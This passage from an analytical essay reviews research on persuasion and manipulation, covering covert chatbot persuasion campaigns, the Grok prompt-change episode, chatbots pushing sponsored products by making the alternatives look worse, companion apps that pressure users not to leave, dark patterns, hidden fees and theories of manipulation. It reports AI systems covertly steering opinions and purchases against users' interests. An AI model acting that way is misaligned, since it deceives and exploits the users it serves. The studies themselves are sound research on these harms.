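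The experiments limit Mercier's claim but don't refute it, because Costello and colleagues deliberately chose theories on which participants had no firm view. Many voters also have no firm view on technical policy questions.

Mercier also expects people to stop listening to a source that keeps getting things wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that this depended on whether people found out about the mistakes. In the third of its four experiments, students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of.

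When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser talked 67% of them out of their correct answer, and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the reliable adviser and 48% for the unreliable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the students were warned in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong.

Students relied heavily on the adviser from the beginning, and did so less only when they saw it make mistakes. Even those who noticed the mistakes could not tell whether the adviser was ill-informed or was misleading them on purpose. The students had little to lose, and Jones and colleagues had picked questions that people often get wrong, so the percentages would probably be lower for decisions that matter more. The need for feedback is still a problem for democracy because, as Schumpeter pointed out,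 voters seldom get feedback on policies.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The episode showed that one change can alter what a chatbot tells a great many people. This change was so clumsy that users quickly noticed, and it remains unclear what a more careful attempt could achieve.

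In the summer of 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran the field experiment on covert persuasion that sceptics of AI's influence have cited. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks, and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

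For the 1,422 people in the covert group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used it without them, but their final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

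The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36. On a bell curve, the first shift would take a person from the middle of the group to above about 51% of it, and the second to above about 64%. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot measure. The overt conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign by 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

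Part of the reason is that many people never received the message. The researchers chose basic income because it comes up naturally in discussions of jobs, money or the effects of AI, and they expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economic news story and suggestions for conversations about the economy. Even so, 40% of the covert group finished the study without a single mention of basic income, and the chatbot brought it up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

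But the message also had little effect on those who received it. The covert instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 points. Dividing the average effect by that share, as in a persuasion rate, gives the effect on the people the message reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 = about 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Because not everyone received the message, the covert campaign was about half as effective as it would otherwise have been, and the rest of the gap is due to the message being weaker. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the average effect was about 0.1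 standard deviations, although these people may have differed from the others in other ways.

Repeated conversations did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. This is some evidence against the fear that a familiar chatbot could gradually change its users' opinions, but exposure was very low, with even the top third averaging fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks.

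People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not trust it less or use it less during the experiment, so the commercial cost of this campaign might have been small. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and either would make the persuasion easier for users and outside auditors to detect.

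The researchers list reasons why their study could overstate or understate the effects of AI persuasion. Persuasion was easier than it would normally be because few Americans have firm views on basic income, and because the researchers paid people to keep talking and added features to steer conversations towards the economy. They expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. But they may have underestimated what a determined company could do. Their instructions were restrained, and they did not train the models to be more persuasive, which Hackenburg and colleagues had found especially effective. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand, and knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion. A company could also slant the sources its chatbot relies on.

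A chatbot could also push one side on many issues at once. That would give it more chances to influence people than pushing a single policy, but it would also change many more answers, which auditors could compare with the chatbot's earlier answers to the same questions.

### From one conversation to an election

The overt conversation shows how far a chatbot can move someone who has agreed to talk about a policy. A chatbot's effect on an electorate also depends, as in Zaller's model, on how many voters have such a conversation. If a chatbot moves the people it reaches by 21 points and reaches 3% of voters, the average effect is 21 × 0.03, or about 0.6 points. That is similar to the effect of Fox News in 2000, and it would matter only in a very close election. If every change were a switch between two candidates, the gap between them would change by twice as much, about 1.3 points.

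The calculation assumes that everyone reached has a full conversation in which the chatbot argues for the same side, and that they respond as the paid participants did. It also assumes that no rival persuades them back and that they do not pass their new opinion on to others. The 21-point figure comes from conversations about an unfamiliar policy, while Lin and colleagues found much smaller movements when chatbots argued about Harris and Trump.

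The figure of 0.6 points also ignores decay. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly two-fifths of the effect remained after a month, and in the later contest with human experts about 15% remained after ten months. Applying those rates to different levels of reach gives these average effects, in percentage points:

| Share of voters reached | Immediately | After one month | After ten months |
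|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

If many more people discussed politics with chatbots, the average effect would grow in proportion. It would grow further if they did so just before voting, because it would have little time to fade. If a one-sided chatbot reached 30% of voters in the last few days, it could decide most competitive elections under these assumptions. If different chatbots favoured different sides, their effects would partly cancel. The danger is therefore greatest if one company's chatbot dominates the market, or if several companies slant theirs in the same direction.

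### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Usage data from around the American midterm elections of November 2026 give some idea of how often people have such conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September. Of these, 5.75% concerned politics, public policy or social issues of any kind, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. On the three researchers' own service, about 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

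These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who discuss an election with a chatbot at least once must be higher. Users who have ten conversations a week, 0.51% of them about the election, will average 0.4 election conversations each over eight weeks. If nobody had more than one, two in five users would have discussed the election. But a minority who follow politics closely probably account for most of these conversations, so the true share is likely well below that, though it could easily be more than 3%. Most of these people were presumably looking something up, and an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to change their vote. Those who follow politics closely also tend to have the most settled views.

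Simon's point that attention is harder to get than agreement applies less when a campaign starts the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that experimented with chatbots that text back and forth with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite being "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns give the chatbot approved material and tell it how to engage voters. It can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what people care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

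NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the trade expect this to revolutionise campaigning, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve. The doubters have a reasonable case. Texts are cheap to send, but a conversation starts only if the voter replies, whereas participants in the experiments were paid to stay for one. Voters also know which candidate a message comes from and can discount it. Even when the chatbot persuades nobody, the replies may be useful, because the campaign can learn from them what its voters want to hear about.

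Campaigns also used AI to make advertisements. This makes them cheaper to produce, and makes it easier to show an opponent doing or saying something that never happened. But viewers still see a short, non-interactive message, so the small effects of conventional advertisements are a better guide to the effects of AI-made ones than the large effects of AI conversations. An AI-made advertisement would probably have to deceive people about something important to have a much larger effect than a conventional one.

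Politicians have also begun trying to change what chatbots tell voters about them, The New York Times reported in July 2026. If they succeed, people who ask a chatbot about a candidate will get slanted answers from a source with no party label, and few will find out whether those answers were right.

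## How far buying decisions can be steered

An online seller designs the page on which customers decide and can test different versions of it on them, whereas a political campaign does not design the ballot paper. Control over the page lets sellers steer people without changing what anyone thinks of the product.

Showing that a steered customer made a mistake is harder, because a purchase looks the same whether or not the buyer really wanted it. So researchers look for cases where people choose differently even though the product and its full price are the same, or where people try to restrain their own future behaviour.

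### Making it tiresome to refuse

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not make with a neutral design. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues report finding almost 2,000 examples in an automated search of more than 11,000 shopping websites.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested how well dark patterns work. They offered Americans taking an online survey an identity theft protection plan that would cost money after a free period. Participants learned only afterwards that the offer was fictitious. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, in which the page recommended accepting and people had to click through further screens to refuse. A third group saw an aggressive version with more screens, including warnings about identity theft that people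 had to wait through.

In figures that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator, 11% of people accepted the plain offer, 26% the mild version and 42% the aggressive version. Counting people who abandoned the survey as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%. On that stricter count, the aggressive design persuaded about 29% of the people who would otherwise have declined (26 of every 89).

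The random assignment shows that the design changed people's answers, but not which answer was right for them. It is hard to believe that those who gave in wanted the plan, though, because Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the monthly price from about $9 to about $39 and found no detectable difference in how many people accepted. People weighing whether the plan was worth the money should have cared more about an extra $30 a month than about the number of screens.

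Extra clicks also affect choices outside surveys. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had volunteers install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie notices they saw on ordinary websites. Hiding some options behind another click was the most effective dark pattern, while changing the notice's appearance had less effect. But people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern, so websites would get much of their consent without tricks.

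### Fees that appear at the checkout

StubHub, a ticket resale website, ran a much larger experiment with real purchases. Since January 2014 it had shown buyers the full price from the start. For about ten days in August 2015, it showed half of its American visitors a lower price and added its fee, about 15%, only at the checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed the behaviour of several million users. Those who saw the fee late spent almost 21% more than the others and were 14.1% more likely to buy at least one ticket. Buyers in this group also spent about 5% more on average and chose seats closer to the stage.

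Suppose someone wants to spend no more than $100 on a ticket. If the site shows full prices, they will pick one with a base price of about $87, which comes to $100 with the fee. If the site hides the fee, they may pick one listed at $100 and then find that it costs $115. Some people will pay the $115 instead of going back to look for a cheaper ticket.

Blake and colleagues used click records to work out why this happened. Visitors who had not yet seen the fee were 19% more likely to select a ticket, but at the final step only 18.5% of them bought, compared with 33.4% of those who had seen the full price all along. The fee evidently surprised many people, who then left, but enough of the others bought for sales to rise overall.

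Surprise cannot be the whole explanation, because showing fees only at checkout also raised spending by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times before and had probably already seen the fee. They still had to work harder to compare tickets, since they had to take each one to the checkout to see its full price. StubHub's fee also differs from the hotel parking charge in Gabaix and Laibson's model, because a wary customer could not avoid it by planning ahead.

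The effect of hiding a fee may depend on how many options buyers have to compare. Blake and colleagues discuss a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. Hiding the surcharge led more people to start buying a ticket, but it also led more to give up at the end, and the two effects cancelled out. A cinemagoer who has chosen a film has little else to decide, while a StubHub customer may be choosing among hundreds of seats.

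It is also unclear how many StubHub buyers regretted what they paid. Those who saw the fees only at checkout were slightly more likely than other buyers to return within a year. They may have been satisfied, or they may have come back despite the fee because they had learned that the site was reliable. After the experiment, StubHub moved its whole site to showing fees only at checkout.

### Subscriptions that nobody cancels

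A single decision to subscribe can lead to years of payments. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used bank card replacements to test whether people still wanted the subscriptions they were paying for. When a card expires or goes missing, the customer usually has to give each service the new card's details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it.

The researchers studied ten popular American services using records from a large card network. The share of original subscribers who remained fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, but by about 8 points a month around the time a card was replaced. The service and its price had not changed, so many of those who left had presumably been paying out of inertia. Spending on the replacement cards soon returned almost to its earlier level, so people probably had not just moved their subscriptions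 to another card.

Einav and colleagues estimated how much inertia raised companies' revenue, using a model in which subscribers only sometimes think about whether to continue. At the average service, subscribers had an 18% chance of doing so in any month, or about once every five or six months. Inertia raised revenue by an estimated 87% on average, with a range from 14% to 230%. At the service with the largest increase, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months and would have lasted 3.9 if subscribers had always been attentive. At a service with the average increase, nearly half the revenue (87 ÷ 187) comes from people who would have left if they had thought about it.

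But typing in a new card number is a nuisance, and may drive away people who would rather stay. About a fifth of those who dropped a service for at least two months returned to it during the roughly two years that the researchers followed them. A second model, in which subscribers pay full attention but find it a hassle to act, fits the data almost as well and puts the average increase in revenue even higher, at about 120%. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the study, Strulov-Shlain accepts that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would prefer not to be customers, but says it is unclear how bad this is without knowing why they do not cancel.

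People can protect themselves from their own inertia if they anticipate it. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than a million readers of a European newspaper were offered either a subscription that renewed automatically or one that ended unless they chose to continue. The study found that automatic renewal reduced the number who signed up by 35%. It benefited the newspaper at first, because many of those who did sign up failed to cancel, but over 20 months it left the newspaper with 23% fewer subscribers.

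Most of these readers expected to be forgetful and allowed for it. The estimates by Einav and colleagues leave out this caution because they start with people who have already subscribed. A company that relies on inertia may therefore gain less than 87% once wary customers stay away. But people who skip a newspaper they would have enjoyed, for fear of forgetting to cancel, are also worse off.

### Time that people would rather not spend

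Social media companies earn more when people stay longer, even though most users pay nothing. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure how much of this use people would rather avoid. In a randomised experiment, they let some participants limit their own future screen time. These participants used social media substantially less, although anyone who already spent exactly as long on their phone as they wanted would have had no use for a limit.

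Allcott and colleagues also paid some people to use social media less for a while. The participants' use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. Putting these results into an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which would be about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on it.

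This figure relies on a judgement about which of a person's wishes should count. The model gives priority to the limit a person sets in advance over the same person's wish to keep scrolling at midnight. Sugden, who defends markets for people whose preferences change during the day, would ask why the earlier wish should have more authority. A fair answer is that people choose these limits voluntarily. But the estimate does not separate the effect of the companies' designs from the temptation that any entertaining product would offer.

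### Why advertising does less

The best evidence suggests that most advertising does little, which is a reason to doubt that companies can easily create desires. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated the effect of television advertising on sales of 288 consumer brands by comparing neighbouring areas that received different amounts of it. Doubling its advertising would increase a typical brand's sales by only about 1%. For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising brought in less than a dollar.

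Like the predictions Zuboff describes, online advertising can look much more effective than it is because it often reaches people who are about to buy anyway. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Tom Blake, Chris Nosko and Steve Tadelis, reports experiments at eBay, which was paying search engines to show its advertisements. When eBay stopped advertising to people who had searched for its name, almost all of those who would have clicked the advertisements used the free link to eBay instead. The company then stopped its other search advertising in some parts of the United States, and sales there barely changed. The advertisements did attract new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought without them.

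An advertisement, like a political message in Zaller's model, has to reach people before it can influence them, and they must then remember it in the shop. Rival brands advertise too, and most people already know which brands they like. A fee at the checkout, by contrast, reaches everybody who gets that far, at the moment they decide, and no rival can interrupt. It also works without changing what anyone believes about the product.

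The two kinds of study measure effects differently. A dark pattern's effect is a percentage of the people who saw a particular screen, while an advertising campaign's effect is a percentage of all sales, including those to people who never saw the ads. The television study also mostly concerns established brands that advertise somewhat more or less, so it cannot show how people's tastes would differ if they had grown up without advertising, which was closer to Galbraith's concern. Its results do make it doubtful that an individual company can produce demand at will.

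### Chatbots that recommend sponsored products

A chatbot that helps someone shop can both persuade them and control which products they see as they decide. It can learn what they want and describe each product in whatever way favours a sponsor. OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026.

In January and February 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one to receive after the experiment. The catalogue held about 5,500 real titles, and participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants unaffected by sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

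| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

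The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade, only 22% of participants reported any bias. Labels helped people identify the sponsored books. Slightly fewer people chose one, but that difference could have been due to chance. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses (2026)* cites a finding by Tang and colleagues that many readers fail to recognise a sponsored recommendation even when the chatbot discloses it.

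Putting sponsored books first had little effect. Most of the effect came from what the chatbot said, and making the alternatives less appealing seemed to matter more than praising the sponsored books. Customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached warnings to the other books or gave them short, flat descriptions. The chatbot rarely made things up outright. Because the models chose their own tactics, these comparisons do not prove which tactics worked. A customer would find it hard to notice that a book had been given a dull description for commercial reasons.

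The stakes were low, however. Participants could then keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead, and in every group more than 60% took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Many evidently did not care much which book they got, and people are easier to steer between options they value about equally. Those the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely than the rest to keep their book, so it did not seem to make people like their choice more.

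Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, but indifference would explain them equally well. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups. Only about a third had kept it before that, so the drop amounts to roughly one in seven of them. Most of the rest were still content with a choice that someone else had influenced.

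The instructions a company gives its chatbot can also work against the customer's financial interests. *Just Ask for a Table (2026)* reports that most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently encouraged it. Users could easily prevent this with a short request. The most effective one made ten open-source models recommend sponsored flights about 47 times less often. But this only helps people who suspect they are being steered, and most participants in the book experiment noticed nothing.

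### Companion chatbots and the moment of goodbye

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, sell a different product, which is more time with the chatbot. Some users say goodbye before they leave, so the app can detect that they are about to go. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond to these goodbyes. In the study, GPT-4o played a user who held a short conversation and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app.

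Five of the apps replied with emotional pressure in an average of 37.4% of cases, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer, and others described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this, so companion chatbots can work without such replies. The audit cannot show whether the other companies designed these replies or their models learned them from fiction or from users' reactions.

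The researchers tested the replies by having 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it used the most effective reply, a hint that it had "one more thing" to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase in engagement as up to fourteenfold, though people stayed only 82 seconds longer on average.

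Participants stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, while the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to argue. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying only to be polite. This is fairly good evidence that the chatbot's replies worked against what people wanted, since people had said they intended to leave before the chatbot tried to change their minds. The evidence is weaker for the hint, because someone who stays to hear an interesting remark may be glad they did.

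In another experiment, 1,137 people each read and rated one of the farewells. They considered all the pressuring replies more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Pleading and physical restraint made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it, but the hint did not. A company that tested its farewells for profit would probably settle on the hint, which kept people longest and annoyed them least. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not depend on a close relationship. Its effect on someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year is unknown.

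### Which purchases still reflect what buyers want

These results most damage the idea of consumer sovereignty where people keep paying without deciding to. Economists who measure welfare by purchases would count the ninth month of a forgotten subscription as a benefit to the subscriber. The company also has less reason to please someone who pays without using the service, so buyers lose some of the power over production that Hutt wanted them to have. Fees shown late in a purchase cause the same problem for Sugden's theorem as hidden hotel charges do. Some StubHub customers presumably passed over a better deal because they could not easily see what each one cost.

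Little of this required the detailed personal knowledge that Harari fears. Luguri and Strahilevitz's dark patterns, StubHub's fees shown late in the purchase, and automatic renewal were not tailored to individuals. They exploited impatience, forgetfulness and the effort of comparing prices. They mostly changed how much people paid and for how long, without making them want anything new.

Many purchases give sellers fewer such opportunities. Someone who buys the same coffee every week, with the full price on the shelf and other brands beside it, can choose again each time and soon finds out if the coffee is bad. The television evidence suggests that advertisers have little influence over such purchases. People take more care over expensive purchases, but these are not necessarily safer. Blake and colleagues suggest that hidden costs may matter most for things people seldom buy, such as houses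 and cars, because buyers have had little chance to learn from experience. None of the experiments involved a purchase that large.

Routine shopping could also become easier to steer if people delegate it to AI. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. A shopper who asks a chatbot to find coffee no longer sees the full range of brands, and may not know why the chatbot left one out.

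## When influence counts as manipulation

A shopper whose chatbot leaves out a brand can still choose sensibly among the rest. Similarly, a persuader can steer people to a particular result without any of them making a mistake. So evidence that someone changed how people voted or what they bought doesn't by itself show that those people were irrational or that anyone manipulated them.

### Steering a judge who reasons perfectly

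Kamenica and Gentzkow work through an example with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad, so the judge convicts whenever guilt seems at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially think the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results in full.

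Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everybody. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with something less thorough, which always flags a guilty defendant but also flags an innocent one with probability 3/7. By Bayes's rule,

P(guilty, given a flag) = (1 × 0.3) ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%

Out of 100 defendants, the investigation flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and why the prosecutor chose this investigation, but cannot tell which of the flagged defendants are guilty.

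No prosecutor could get more than 60% of defendants convicted. A Bayesian judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the judge's initial belief, here a 30% chance of guilt. If the judge convicts a share c of defendants, and believes each of them at least 50% likely to be guilty, then 0.5 × c cannot exceed 0.3, so c cannot exceed 0.6.

The investigation does not make the judge more accurate. Acquitting everybody would have been right in 70 cases out of 100, and with the prosecutor's evidence the judge is still right in 70, correctly convicting 30 people and correctly acquitting 40. Only the prosecutor benefits, and 30 innocent people are convicted. If the judge required 75% certainty of guilt to convict, the prosecutor would have to design a test that flagged only 10 innocent people, and the judge would be right in 90 cases. Persuaders can thus supply better evidence when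 their audience is harder to convince.

The example works only if the prosecutor cannot hide or distort the result. A campaign that commissions ten polls and publishes only the most flattering one is hiding results, so voters who think it was the only poll will misjudge what it shows.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the prosecutor as "manipulating" the judge's action, but philosophers might not. They have no agreed definition of manipulation, and Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it. The main proposed definitions differ on what makes an influence manipulative.

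In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that someone intentionally imposes on another person's decision. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a bias or a moment of distress, and personal data helps them find one, but influence can be manipulative without either, as long as it is hidden.

They illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one story, friends parade the finest martinis in front of the person, who gives in. The person knows what the friends are doing, so this is temptation, not manipulation. In another, different friends secretly agree to prevent the drinking, and post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know the person will see them. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though it leads to a decision the person would agree is better.

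Cass Sunstein doubts that hiddenness can be the test for manipulation, because it is hard to say how much has to be in the open. For example, it is unclear whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people need only be able to rely on reasonable assumptions. Anyone can see that health officials are trying to scare smokers into quitting. It would be different if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers.

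That is a good reply, but the definition leads Susser and colleagues to deny that an open guilt trip is manipulation, since the target can see it coming. Some of the companion chatbots pleaded openly with users not to leave, and people who read those messages still rated them as manipulative.

The philosopher Robert Noggle's account fits such cases better. As Susser and colleagues summarise it, beliefs should be true, desires should be for things a person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator moves one of these away from its ideal, which puts the target in a faulty mental state. Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. Irving might exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make Tonya feel guilty about hers, or put her in a mood that makes his seem more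 appropriate than it is. If the guilt is undeserved, making her feel it is manipulative even if she sees exactly what Irving is doing.

In Noggle's original version, the ideals are the manipulator's own. A campaigner who spreads panic and sincerely shares it is therefore not manipulating anyone, just as a person who repeats a falsehood in good faith is not lying. This is reasonable for people but hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no view about how frightened anyone should be. The philosopher Anne Barnhill avoids this difficulty by defining manipulation as influence that makes people fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically bad for them. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, objects that a dealer can manipulate someone into buying a car they end up enjoying.

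In that article, Sunstein himself counts an influence as manipulation if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he called manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. He demonstrated by telling the interviewer how sad he would be, with two children and two dogs to look after, if people didn't like his book. Nothing about this appeal was hidden, so Susser and colleagues would presumably not call it manipulation.

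The word "sufficiently" narrows Sunstein's test. Without it, a friend who recommends a film in a cheerful voice would be a manipulator. Susser and colleagues object to the word because Sunstein also says that police may be justified in manipulating a kidnapper. They ask whether influence that is justified has sufficiently engaged the kidnapper's reflection after all. Sunstein had already answered this in a 2015 footnote, which explains that the word refers to how much reflection takes place, not whether the influence is justified. His book *Manipulation* (2025) likewise separates the definition from the moral verdict. But he does not say how much reflection is enough, and he accepts that manipulation comes in degrees.

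Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does not manipulate the judge on any of the three accounts. The investigation is public, and the judge thinks hard about the evidence and ends up with exactly the belief it supports. Yet thirty innocent people are convicted. So showing that nobody manipulated the voters in an election would not show that they chose as they would have with better evidence.

### The same cases under each account

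The accounts disagree more clearly about ordinary cases. Suppose an employer enrols staff in a pension, tells them so, and lets them leave by ticking a box. Suppose a campaign makes a true but one-sided argument for its candidate. Or suppose a chatbot argues for a policy by making dozens of claims faster than anyone could check them.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) |
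|---|---|---|---|
| Pension default | No | No, unless staff mistake it for advice tailored to them | Borderline, since it works on people who don't think about it |
| True but one-sided case | Only if the audience can't tell what it is for | Yes, if it is meant to leave a false impression | Depends on how it makes the case |
| Chatbot with dozens of claims | Yes, if its purpose is hidden or the flood of facts misleads people about the strength of the case | Yes, if people end up with false beliefs or unwarranted confidence | Probably |

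Automatic pension enrolment is a problem for any definition of manipulation based only on exploiting weaknesses in people's reasoning. It relies on inertia, as a forgotten subscription does, yet few people would call it manipulative. The difference is partly how easy it is to leave. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters interview, Sunstein's example of manipulation is a service that people can join with one click but can leave only by travelling to an inconvenient office and sitting through meetings. It also matters whether the employer is open about its reasons. If it had picked the pension provider in return for a secret commission, the default would be a hidden influence, and staff who took it as disinterested advice would have a false belief.

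A true message is not manipulative just because it is one-sided. Everyone in a courtroom knows that the defence lawyer will leave out whatever hurts the client. Sunstein's examples of manipulation do more than leave things out. One is a campaign advertisement that sets ugly photographs of an opponent to terrifying music while a narrator reads accurate quotations out of context. Another is a health warning that people who fail to do something will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein considers the warning mildly manipulative, though possibly justified if it saves lives. On Noggle's account, it is manipulative because "triple", though true, leaves most people with an exaggerated idea of the danger, and whoever chose the word presumably knew that it would.

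The same reasoning applies to a partisan news channel that leaves out facts damaging to its side. Viewers can allow for the omissions if they treat the channel as they would a defence lawyer. But if they assume that a news channel would have told them about anything important, the influence is hidden from them in Susser and colleagues' sense.

The chatbot is the hardest case to classify because it uses facts and arguments, as rational persuasion is supposed to. But in the contest between AI and human experts, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. Nobody can weigh claims at that rate, and the number of claims is weak evidence of a strong case when the program could produce as many for the other side.

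Existing experiments can't show how much of the AI's success depended on this pace. Limiting its speed and message length eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, but also deprived participants of information that may have been useful. A better test would present the claims to one group in conversation, and give another group the same claims in writing and a day to check them. If the written version persuaded far fewer people, that would suggest the conversation had worked by overwhelming participants.

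Sunstein's practical sign of manipulation, which applies across these cases, is that people feel betrayed, with good reason, when they find out about it. Researchers can partly measure this by telling people how they were influenced and seeing whether they change their minds. In the experiment with sponsored books, disclosure led roughly one in seven of those who would have kept their book to give it up. Most employees who learn how a pension default works stay enrolled, although inertia would keep many of them there anyway.

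### An experiment with manipulative tactics

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They distinguish the harm of being manipulated from the harm of whatever the person then believes or does, and they set out to measure the two separately.

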